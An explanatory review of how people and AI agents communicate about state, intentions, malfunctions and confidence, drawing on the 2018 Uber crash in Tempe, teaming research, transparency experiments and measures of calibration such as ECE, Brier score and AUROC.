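# How humans and AI agents tell each other about malfunctions, confidence and new information

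## Why do people and machines that share a task need to report to each other?

People and AI agents that share a task exchange messages to keep track of what each is doing, how sure it is, what it will do next and what has gone wrong. In this literature, an agent is a machine that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal, such as the software that flies or drives a vehicle, or a language model that can run programs and send email. A human-machine team, often called a human-autonomy team or human-AI team, has at least one person and one agent who depend on each other to finish a task. Researchers have studied such teams for about four decades, first in aircraft cockpits, then in cars, drones and robots, and lately in work with language models. Much of this research concerns authority, the right to decide or act on a given part of the task. A person cannot take over in time without knowing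 that the machine can no longer do its part, and the machine cannot detect whether anyone is ready to take over unless it has information about the person.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90, while a safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the last seconds before the crash.

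| Seconds before impact | What the driving software registered | Signal to the safety driver | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Nothing yet | None | Looked down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | An object, classed as a vehicle, outside the car's path | None | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The same object, classed by turns as "other", vehicle and bicycle; still outside the car's path | None | Kept looking down |
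| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around it | None | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path; emergency; the software held back braking for one second | None | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Collision still imminent; the software planned a gradual slowdown | Audible alert | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged by the driver's steering | None | Turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

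The software never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it entered a phase Uber called action suppression, in which it withheld braking for one second, or until the driver took control, while it checked whether the hazard was real. Uber had introduced the pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. No alert marked the start of the pause, since Uber expected the driver to notice the hazard herself. After that second, avoiding the collision still required braking harder than the software's limit of 0.71 g, and the design did not allow hard braking merely to soften an impact. The car therefore sounded an alert, a fifth of a second before it hit Herzberg.

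According to phone records, the driver was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the console, and she looked there 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond.

Several messages could have passed between the car and its driver but did not. From 5.2 seconds before impact, the software was tracking something that it could not classify consistently, but neither the tablet nor the speakers conveyed this. At 1.2 seconds, it had detected an emergency and was holding back the brakes, again without alerting the driver. The driver also got no warning from Volvo's own collision-avoidance systems, because Uber's software switched them off whenever it drove. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies,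 and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems on, assuming ideal sensors. The factory warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the automatic brakes would have engaged at 1.4 seconds, avoiding the collision in 17 of 20 variants of Herzberg's path. A driver who reacted to the warning in about a second would have started braking at about the same time as the automatic brakes.

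The car, in turn, received no information about the driver's attention. A camera filmed her face, but nothing evaluated the video while she drove, and supervisors rarely looked at such recordings afterwards. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had also put a second person in the passenger seat to log events on a laptop. In the NTSB's view, that person could also have spotted a hazard and reminded the driver of her duties. Uber dropped the second person less than five months before the crash, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car (Fortune, 2019).

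Poor communication was only part of what went wrong at Tempe. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the software. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the drop in attention that comes with supervising a machine that usually works. Some of Uber's fixes made the software act instead of sending a message. It now brakes hard even if that can only reduce the force of a crash, and it keeps an object's history when the object's classification changes. Reporting still matters when the software improves, because a system under test will fail in ways its designers have not foreseen, and the research the NTSB reviewed found that people detect failures less well the rarer the failures are. Improving the software therefore makes the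 person a weaker backup, unless something prompts them to look up.

### Joint activity and common ground

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) addresses why silence does so much damage by starting from ordinary conversation. It extends the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of how two people talk to each other to cover relay races, road traffic, surgery and machines. The paper defines an activity as joint if the parties intend to work together and what each one does depends on what the other does. Two musicians playing the same piece in separate rooms are not playing a duet, because neither is responding to the other. It is debatable whether software can intend anything, but the dependence in Tempe ran both ways. The driver relied on the software for the ordinary driving, and the software was designed to rely on her in emergencies.

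Parties to a joint activity must be able to predict and redirect one another. Both abilities depend on common ground, meaning what the members of a team know and know that the others know. Common ground comes from the training and conventions they bring with them, the events they have been through together, and the present state of the work, as when two players look at the same chessboard. Each party sees different data and interprets them differently, so common ground erodes as the work goes on and someone has to keep repairing it. Klein and colleagues describe a usually tacit agreement to do this repair work, which includes a duty to tell the others before dropping out. In their example, two cars travel in convoy and only the first driver knows the way. If she stops leading without letting the second driver know, he will keep following her.

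They also describe how common ground most often fails. One party assumes that another knows something, but the other does not know it and does not realize there is anything to ask. The lack of questions then looks like proof that all is well. The Tempe crash fits this pattern closely. The design relied on the driver having seen the hazard, but the driver had heard no alert and so had no new reason to look up. During the one-second pause, neither the car nor the driver braked.

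The standard defense is closed-loop communication, in which the sender gives a message, the receiver repeats back what they understood, and the sender confirms or corrects it. Pilots and air traffic controllers do this routinely. When a controller clears a flight to descend to 8,000 feet, the pilot reads back the altitude and the flight's call sign. If the pilot reads back 6,000, the controller corrects it at once. The procedure guards against assuming that a message has been understood because it was sent. Klein and colleagues explain this mistake with the image of a ladder. A message has to get the receiver's attention, and the receiver then has to take in its content, understand it and act on it. Someone who acts on a message has very probably read it, because reading comes earlier on the ladder.

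A readback is better at confirming that a message was heard than that it was understood. Klein and colleagues recount a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami that a dispatcher had rerouted around a line of thunderstorms. The next air traffic control center put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain agreed, assuming that the controllers there knew about the weather, but they knew only part of it. The aircraft circled behind the storms until fuel ran low and the crew flew through them. A flawless readback of the route would not have helped, because the reason for the earlier change had been lost. Klein and colleagues doubt in general that reporting back is enough, partly because people tend to do it only when they are already unsure. That objection has less force in a cockpit, where the readback is routine. Their other advice, to give the purpose of a request along with the request,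 applies there too.

A channel is any means by which one side's message reaches the other, such as a display, an alarm, speech, a chat window, a log or a stop button. A feedback loop consists of a message, the change it causes in the receiver's belief or action, and the sender's observation of that change. The Tempe car completed such a loop on the same trip. The NTSB's data show that 19 minutes and 25 seconds before the crash, the car alerted the driver that the software was disengaging. Three seconds later she took manual control. Steering, braking and accelerating were also channels back to the software, because any of them disengaged it at once. If she had done nothing after the early warning that precedes a planned disengagement, the car was designed to give a second alert and slow down gradually. She then tagged the event on the tablet and, ten seconds after taking over, engaged the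 software again. Control had passed from the machine to her and back in 13 seconds, with a signal for each transfer. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the design again left the emergency to the driver, this time without a signal.

### From automation surprises to teams

Researchers were late to recognize that machines should give their operators this kind of report. Early human-factors research, from about 1951, compared what people and machines do well and divided the work accordingly. That division proved too simple, because people and machines share many functions and because automating part of a job changes the rest of it. By 1989 Earl Wiener was describing airline pilots who could not work out what their flight computers were doing, why, or what they would do next. Researchers came to call this an automation surprise, in which the machine acts on a setting or rule that the person does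 not know is in force.

A simulator study from 2000 by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, retold by Klein and colleagues, shows how much one small message from a machine can matter. Pilots had programmed an approach to runway 24L with a series of altitude limits. Air traffic control then moved them to runway 24R. When a pilot entered the new runway, the flight computer accepted it and deleted the altitude limits, which still applied. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the displays. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened, 12 noticed but were too late to keep the aircraft within the limits, and two recovered in time. A human copilot would have kept applying the limits, or asked. Findings like this one turned attention from individual displays to the partnership between people and machines. From the early 1990s, researchers wrote of making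 automation a "team player", an aim that Klein, Woods and others also set out as ten challenges.

Agents built on language models make this work harder in new ways. The Tempe software had a few object classes and a fixed set of alerts, and the flight computer deleted altitude limits the same way every time, so training could in principle have taught pilots to expect it. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that the newer agents differ in three respects. They choose and revise their steps while they work, so nobody can know everything they will do until they finish. They report in free text, which can be fluent whether or not there is evidence behind it. And the "same" agent may behave differently next week, after a model update, a changed instruction or a new entry in its memory. The first difference matters most when an agent works unwatched for a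 long time, because a person who returns at the end has missed the events that would have maintained common ground and must rebuild it from the agent's own account. Lou and colleagues also suggest that frequent updates could widen a misunderstanding instead of correcting it, but their paper is a commentary without experiments of its own, so this is a conjecture that still needs testing.

### Teammate or tool

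Researchers have disagreed for at least twenty years about whether to call such a machine a teammate. Those in favor can point to how people behave. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023), a review mostly critical of the word, reports that people respond socially even to plain computers, and that in some studies they team as readily with robots as with other people. Others start from how people and machines depend on each other. *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* (2022) treats the self-driving Uber car and its driver as a team of two, and concludes that a machine in such a team must be able to tell its human partners when it detects a change in context that affects their performance.

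The case against treating machines as teammates rests on what they lack. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* argues that trusting another person means accepting that what they do could hurt you. A machine has nothing to lose, and people cannot count on it to understand what they stand to lose. Autonomy also differs, because a person's autonomy is self-government, while a machine's is permission that people grant after testing and can withdraw. The review finds similar confusion in experiments. Some researchers define trust as a willingness to depend on another without controlling it, then report that participants trusted a robot more when they controlled it, so it is hard to say what they measured. William Clancey had made a related objection by 2004, proposing to call agents assistants because real collaborators have projects of their own.

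These positions conflict less than they seem to, since one describes people and the other describes machines. An experiment by Walliser and colleagues, summarized in the 2023 review, illustrates both. Participants worked with a human or artificial partner, either as a teammate or as a tool to direct. Those in the teammate condition sent more messages about the task, and they sent as many to the artificial partner as to the human one. But participants sent messages about performance, information and acknowledgment only to humans. If that holds more widely, people will talk to an agent as a colleague but won't confirm that they received its messages. Klein and colleagues took a middle position, keeping the word "team" as a guide for designers while granting that no machine existing or in prospect at the time could take on the full obligations of a partner. At best, they imagined a machine that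 was something like a young child, literal-minded and poor at anticipating what others need.

Whether designers think of an agent as a teammate or a tool affects what they build. A designer who thinks of a teammate will have the agent announce its goals and next actions, accept redirection and take account of the person's state. The risk is that a humanlike voice or eye contact leads people to expect abilities the machine does not have. Designers who think of a tool will focus on how the person controls it. The 2023 review quotes guidelines from McDermott and colleagues that say the operator should be able to redirect the system, override it and stay in command. The review adds that the person may not be ready for a handover, so it may be better for the machine to alert them and continue with something it can do safely.

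The two approaches differ most clearly on who should watch the driver. A car acting as a teammate would detect that the driver had looked away, but Klein and colleagues cite long-standing skepticism, from Charles Billings and from their co-author Woods, about machines that infer a person's state and adjust to it. Someone who regards the car as a tool would leave watching the driver to another person. Uber drew on both approaches when it resumed testing in December 2018. A camera now sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds, and a second person again sits in the passenger seat.

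## What must each side tell the other?

The chime that Uber added after the Tempe crash addresses one problem, the driver's attention. To find such problems before an accident, designers need a general account of what the members of a human-machine team must know about each other. Some researchers start from how people and machines depend on each other's work, and others from what a person needs to see of an agent's reasoning.

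### Observability, predictability and directability

Christoffersen and Woods asked in 2002 how automated systems could become team players. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) answers with three requirements. Observability means that each member shows the others the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. Predictability means that each member acts consistently enough for the others to rely on it when they plan their own actions. Directability means that members can change what the others do through orders, advice or warnings. Each requirement also applies to the receiving side: members must notice and interpret the others' signals, plan around their likely actions and accept their direction.

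In an earlier paper, also called *Coactive Design*, Johnson and colleagues explain why both sides of a team must be equipped to communicate. An operator can't learn a robot's status if the robot has no way to report it, and a person who could help with navigation can't do so if the robot's navigation software doesn't accept outside guidance.

A field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007), which Johnson and colleagues describe, found three problems when a team of scientists worked with a distant robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, so when something went wrong they lacked the context to work out what. They also struggled to understand why the robot had made certain decisions, and they had no control over actions that only the robot could perform.

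The ten challenges that Klein, Woods and others published in 2004 cover the same subject in more detail, and several of them concern signals. An agent should make its status and intentions obvious, interpret its teammates' signals about their own status and intentions, help direct attention to the changes that matter, and take part in renegotiating goals when the situation changes. Status includes how close an agent is to its limits. When ice on an aircraft's wings makes the lift uneven, the automation can compensate without any sign to the crew until it has almost reached the limit of what it can correct. The crew may then take over too late, or unprepared. A display showing level flight would be accurate throughout, but it would not show how much the automation was compensating.

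Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and they decide how much to send by finding where team members depend on each other. They break the task into subtasks and list the knowledge, skills and resources each one requires. For each subtask, they rate every possible performer on a color scale from fully able to unable, and rate everyone else on whether they could help. Suppose a robot recognizes coffee mugs most of the time and a person can help with the rest. The robot has to show the person what it sees, and the person needs a way to correct the label. Ongoing reports on a subtask are of little use if nobody could help with it.

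Some of these dependencies are hard, which means the work cannot go on without help. Others are soft, which means the work could continue but a message makes it go better. Johnson and colleagues' examples of such messages include "I'm running late" and "It has started to rain." They suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies, but this is an impression from their own work, and they give no measurements.

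### Three levels of transparency

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed a model of transparency, meaning how well an operator can tell an agent's state, reasons and likely next steps from what it shows. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019), which Chen co-wrote, describes the model's three levels. At level 1, the agent shows its current plan as it understands it. Level 2 adds the logic behind the plan, and level 3 adds the outcomes the agent predicts and how likely it thinks they are. For example, an agent directing several drones might show that it is sending drone 1 to a bridge, that it chose this drone because it has the fullest battery, and that it expects an 80 percent chance of usable pictures within five minutes.

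The levels follow Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is going on, understands what it means and projects what will happen next. They define what observability requires and make the agent easier to predict. But they do not cover directability, so an operator who can see all three levels still needs a way to change the plan.

### What the person has to tell the agent

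Handing over a task creates a new need to communicate. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog makes up for the missing sight, but once it leads the way, its owner has to control where it goes. Similarly, an operator who leaves route planning to software has to tell it the trip's purpose and limits, and any later changes to them.

An agent can seldom work these things out alone. Barnes and colleagues point out that agents know little of the world outside their models and lack a theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone else is thinking. A person asked to put down a glass of water will look for a table, but the words themselves don't rule out dropping it. Language models interpret such requests far better than the systems of 2019 did, but even understanding a request perfectly doesn't give them facts that the person hasn't mentioned.

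In another of their examples, an agent has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge, and the robot falls behind schedule just as the job becomes more urgent. The operator can raise the importance the agent gives to timeliness and then assess its revised plan, or suggest redirecting a drone and let the agent work out the implications. Both messages deal with the bridge, but with the first the agent also learns about the operator's priorities, which it could apply to its other vehicles. The drone suggestion fixes only this case unless the operator adds the reason.

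The agent also needs to know whether the person is available. In a system that Fong built in 2001, which Johnson and colleagues took as their starting point, a robot could ask its operator whether the shapes ahead were rocks or whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. Silence could mean that the operator was busy, had not seen the question or did not know the answer. A message such as "busy for five minutes" would let the robot choose between waiting and taking a safer route. Barnes and colleagues describe agents that take over some decisions while the operator is overloaded and return them afterwards. Such an agent has to learn about the overload, either from the person or from some measurement.

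### Seven kinds of message

The table combines these accounts for an invented team of one operator and a software agent with three drones, searching a flooded valley for missing people. It lists the operator's workload and availability under state, goals and constraints under intention, and corrections under discovery.

| Message | Agent to person | Person to agent | What the receiver should revise |
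|---|---|---|---|
| State | Drone 2 is over the bridge with 30 percent of its battery left | I am guiding a boat crew and cannot answer for five minutes | What the sender can do now, and how soon it can respond |
| Intention | Drone 2 will finish the north bank, then return to recharge | Search the houses before the fields, and keep clear of the helicopter's route | Its own next steps, so that the two plans fit together |
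| Reasons | Drone 1 is taking the longer route because of wind over the ridge | The houses come first because the water there is rising | Whether the plan still makes sense if circumstances change |
| Confidence | The shape on the roof is a person, with a probability of 70 percent | I think it is a person, but the picture is blurred | How much to check before acting |
| Malfunction | Drone 3's camera froze four minutes ago | My map has stopped updating | Which recent reports to discard, and who should take over the work |
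| Compromise | Drone 3's satellite position contradicts its motion sensors, so someone may be faking the signal | Someone else has used my account, so ignore the last order | Whether to believe or obey anything that came through that channel |
| Discovery | A second road into the valley is still dry | That shape is a chimney | The shared picture of the situation, and perhaps the goal |

Most of these messages add to what the receiver knows, but reports of malfunction or compromise also cast doubt on earlier messages. If the operator learns that a camera froze four minutes ago, any house that the agent has marked as empty since then needs to be checked again. Compromise casts doubt on the report itself, because an attacker who controls a drone's messages may also control its account of the problem. Chen's levels and the ten challenges cover teammates that may be unclear, silent or failing,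 but they do not treat an attack as a separate case.

### Does showing more of the agent's reasoning help?

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested three levels of transparency on participants who gave orders to a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Each participant completed eight missions at each of the three levels. In three of the eight, outside information, such as intelligence or what the commander wanted, made the agent's advice wrong. Participants therefore had to use the advice most of the time but recognize when it was wrong.

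Participants' performance rose with the agent's level of transparency, as did their trust in the agent and their ratings of its usability. Neither workload nor response time increased, although earlier research had found that such gains came with more effort and slower responses. Barnes and colleagues review this experiment and two others, in which agents supported infantry and planned a convoy's route. Across the three, participants accepted bad advice less often and also rejected good advice less often. A display that only made people more trusting would have led them to reject good advice less often but accept bad advice more often.

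The benefits of transparency are less consistent when the agent also shows how unsure it is. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) covers two studies of interfaces built on Chen's model. Operators trusted the agents more as transparency increased, but their trust stopped rising once the display included uncertainty. That may be good if the agent is sometimes wrong. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) describes an evaluation of a vehicle-management interface. Operators seemed to find the interface less usable when it showed uncertainty, but they performed better and relied more on key parts of it. A designer who considered only the usability ratings might therefore remove helpful information.

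As Barnes and colleagues concede, these experiments tested static decisions. Each trial showed a single moment and did not depend on the one before. In the flooded valley, the water would keep rising while the operator read the agent's reasons, so a plan could be out of date by the time the operator had checked it. The results support showing reasons and predictions to someone who has time to choose between plans, but they are much weaker evidence for doing so when the person is also moving, steering or searching.

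### When the agent also asks questions

In *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, Lakhmani (2019) had participants work with a simulated robot on a task similar to a cordon and search, in which soldiers seal off an area and search it. In some conditions the robot only gave information, while in others it also asked the participant for information. Lakhmani separately varied whether the robot showed only its own decision process or also its prediction of the participant's decisions.

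Participants found the robot that asked questions more animate, likeable and intelligent, but they missed more targets when they worked with it. This is another reason not to judge a channel by how much people enjoy using it. Answering the robot also reduced the number of targets that participants identified correctly, but only when the robot showed just its own decision process. There was no such reduction when it also showed its prediction of what the participant would decide. Perhaps questions take less effort when people can see what the robot already assumes about them, because they only have to confirm or correct it. If this guess is right, it would be better for agents to show what they assume about a person before they ask about it.

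### An agent that announced its next action

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) studied an agent that stated its intentions but could not take in anything the person said. The person and the agent played Overcooked-AI, a cooperative cooking game that is a standard test for human-agent teams. The two players fetch onions, fill pots and serve soup in the same kitchen. Inside the agent, a "manager" program picks one of twelve subtasks, such as fetching a dish, and a "worker" program carries it out. When the agent announces the manager's choice, it therefore accurately reports what is driving its behavior at that moment, and nobody has to reconstruct a reason afterwards.

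A true report can still be useless. The manager chooses again at every time step and often switches, even when the agent's task is stable. Eight graduate students who tried an early version with continuous announcements found them confusing and went back to concentrating on the game. Fernandes and Sardinha then limited the announcements mainly to moments that should matter to a partner. The agent sent a message when the human player was in its way, when it was about to take an essential step, when it had walked a certain distance and when it changed subtask, with at least six seconds between messages.

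In the main experiment, 38 people played four rounds of 80 seconds each. Fourteen played with a silent agent, 14 could read its announcements at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard the same words in a synthetic voice. Players who received announcements scored 114 points on average and the others 125, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136). Those with announcements improved faster, by 9.3 points a round compared with 4.6, but this difference was not significant either. Since their average was no higher, they may have started further behind. Workload also did not differ significantly. With so few players, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

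The groups did differ clearly in how they felt about the agent. Players rated their bond with it on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.23 for those who heard the announcements, 4.26 for those who could read them, and 4.65 for those with the silent agent. One player with the silent agent thought the two of them had become friends.

The players' comments show what they wanted instead. One who heard the announcements said the agent cooperated but was impossible to coordinate with, because it could only guess what the player wanted and took no instructions. This player wanted to divide the tasks. Another suggested that the agent notice the human's mistakes and propose a fix, such as getting out of the way, instead of stating its own goal. A player who read the messages noticed that the agent kept announcing one thing and doing another, and began to watch its actions instead of its messages.

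Fernandes and Sardinha trace these complaints to the agent's design. The manager does not plan beyond the present step, so a statement such as "I'll serve the soup" could be true when the agent made it and false a moment later. The agent also has no model of its partner. It treats the player's position as part of the kitchen's layout, so it cannot recognize that the player is heading for the same pot and offer to swap jobs. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, the announcements made the agent more observable but no more predictable, and players still could not direct it.

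Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that the voice made matters worse because speech leads people to expect a partner that sticks to what it says. Other explanations are possible. Several players in the text group did not notice the messages until later rounds, so they would have missed the earlier contradictions. The voice came from each player's own browser, and poor voice quality could have lowered the ratings by itself. Only ten people heard the voice, and most of the sample were experienced gamers. Experience may well matter. Fernandes and Sardinha summarize a Minecraft experiment by Paleja and colleagues (2021) in which short status messages helped novices, while explanations made experts perform worse. Fernandes and Sardinha would keep the voice but have the agent commit to plans for longer and give it a model of the person.

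### Choosing content, timing and form together

Moving the same sentences from the screen to a speaker changed how players felt about the agent, so designers need to consider a message's form from the start. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, propose a way to choose form and content together. They place every message about an agent's intentions in a cube with three axes. One axis is the content, which may be the agent's current state, its reasoning or its expected future. Like Chen's model, this division draws on Endsley, but Li and colleagues put planned actions at the third level, while Chen's model puts the plan at the first. Another axis is how much of the task the message covers, from an immediate action through a short sequence of steps to the overall goal. The last axis is the sense used to receive the message, usually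 sight, hearing or touch.

They work through three cases. A delivery drone landing in a yard beeps at regular intervals so that neighbors who may be looking elsewhere know it is there and what it is doing. When a robot helping a worker to drill is ready for the next joint step, it vibrates a device the worker wears, because workshop noise could drown out a beep. A car whose driver is rushing to the airport projects two routes onto the road before setting off, with the time and cost of each. The driver needs to compare the options, which is easier by eye, and can still refuse the car's suggestion.

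When to send a message depends partly on the other choices. Li and colleagues advise that signals about the agent's present state should arrive within milliseconds of the relevant action, while predictions can wait for a lull. They also recommend more detail during planning than during execution, and more for people who are new to the task. In the flood search, the agent could sound a tone as a drone descends near rescuers and show the next hour's search plan on a map that the operator checks between calls. Li and colleagues label the axis for the span of the task "when", but knowing the span only narrows down when to send a message. A message about the overall goal can still arrive while the operator is talking to a boat crew, and how disruptive that is depends on what the operator is doing.

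Li and colleagues illustrate the cube, a design aid, with scenarios but do not test it in an experiment. Designers can use it to notice that a product sends everything to a screen, or that nobody has tried touch for messages about long-term goals. Li and colleagues also claim that a combination that works in a warehouse will often work in a hospital with little change, which needs evidence from both places. The cube has no axis for how long the agent will keep to the plan it announces, so "I'll serve the soup" would have the same position whether the agent was about to serve it or would switch to an onion at the next time step.

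## How should an agent state its confidence?

In the flood search, the agent reported a 70 percent probability that a shape on a roof was a person. An operator with one free boat has to decide whether to send it at once or look at the picture first. An agent's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer or action being right. How useful that number is to the operator depends on two properties, and an agent can have either without the other. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If the agent is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the shapes it rates at 70 percent are people. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the agent discriminates well, shapes that are people tend to get higher numbers than chimneys.

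### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, set out the standard measures. To find the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort an agent's reports into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its reports that were right:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the number of reports, nₖ is the number in group k, aₖ is the share of that group that was right, and cₖ is the group's average stated confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration. The score depends somewhat on how researchers divide the reports into groups, and small groups raise it.

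The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where yᵢ is 1 if report i was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and an agent gets its best expected score by stating the true probability.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right report has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

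AUROC = P(c right > c wrong) + ½ × P(c right = c wrong)

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, higher confidence goes with more errors.

For example, an agent makes 100 reports. It states 90 percent confidence in 60 of them, of which 45 are right, and 60 percent confidence in the other 40, of which 24 are right. The 60 percent group is perfectly calibrated, since 24 of 40 is 60 percent. The 90 percent group is right only 75 percent of the time, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Each right report at 90 percent adds 0.01 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.81, while right and wrong reports at 60 percent add 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36 = 22.2, which gives a Brier score of 0.222 per report. The AUROC compares each of the 69 right reports with each of the 31 wrong ones, which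 makes 2,139 pairs. The right report has the higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 pairs, and the two tie in 1,059. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 1,249.5 / 2,139, or about 0.58.

Suppose another agent gets the same 69 reports right but always states 69 percent. It is perfectly calibrated and has a slightly better Brier score than the original agent, but a person couldn't tell from its numbers which reports to check. The table also includes a version of the original agent that states 75 percent instead of 90.

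| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Errors found by checking 40 reports, least confident first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 reports at 90%, 40 at 60% | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 | 16 |
| All 100 at 69% | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 | About 12, by chance |
| 60 reports at 75%, 40 at 60% | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 | 16 |

The Brier score, where lower is better, splits into parts that explain this ranking. An agent that always states the average success rate scores 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.214. Relative to that, the original agent's score is 0.005 lower because its two groups differ in accuracy, but 0.0135 higher because it is overconfident. Correcting the overconfidence removes the 0.0135 penalty and keeps the 0.005 improvement. It does not change the AUROC, because the reports stay in the same order.

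Whether discrimination or calibration matters more depends on the decision. Someone with time to check 40 reports needs discrimination, while someone deciding whether to act on a single report needs calibration. Suppose that acting on a right report saves an hour and acting on a wrong one wastes five. If reports stated at 90 percent confidence were right that often, acting on one would save 24 minutes on average. They are actually right 75 percent of the time, so acting on one loses 30 minutes on average.

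### Where the number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the model's confidence from the probabilities of the letters A to D. For short answers, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the model's confidence.

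Token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is, which can differ from how likely it is to be right. For example, a model splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", although they mean the same thing. Developers of many commercial models also do not reveal these probabilities. As a workaround, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, used a separate, open model to compute the probability of an agent's final action. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, this was about as informative as always stating 69 percent confidence. Its AUROC for telling successes from failures was 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. Its calibration error was still only 0.10, as its average confidence of 69 percent was close to the agents' 73 percent success rate.

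You can ask any model for a percentage, but the answers are usually too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that current models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. Applying the same downward correction to every task would therefore make the estimates for the easiest tasks worse. Stated percentages can be far off even with recent models. King and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read other agents' finished runs and estimate the chance that each had succeeded. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a set of office tasks that the agents completed 39 percent of the time, its calibration error was 0.58 and its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level.

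A model can answer the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as its confidence, which requires neither token probabilities nor a stated number. This catches errors that vary between attempts, but gives high confidence to a misunderstanding that recurs in every sample. King and colleagues had a model judge each run ten times and used the share of "true" verdicts as its confidence. The calibration error was 0.45 on two of their three benchmarks. They also scored each method by the value of using its confidence estimates to accept or decline results, where declining everything scores zero. Repeated judgments scored between −7.6 and −13.9, by far the worst of any method, because the measure heavily penalizes confident failures. Repeating the agent's whole run instead of the verdict would take far more computation, and is unacceptable when the run sends real emails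 or changes real records.

Asking different models does not remove shared errors either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models predict whether coding tasks would succeed. The models agreed on 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct.

Estimators can be trained on runs whose outcomes are known. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model to state, at every step, its chance of finishing the task. The reward for a stated confidence c was 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals p, so the expected reward is highest when the model states its true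 chance of success.

On ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent fetches and moves objects, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 after training. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning its average success rate. Only 5.7 percent of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's mean stated confidence fell from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent. The agent also got somewhat better at telling which steps would lead to success. Among the 10 percent of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49 percent to between 56 and 66 percent, although each version of the training ran only once.

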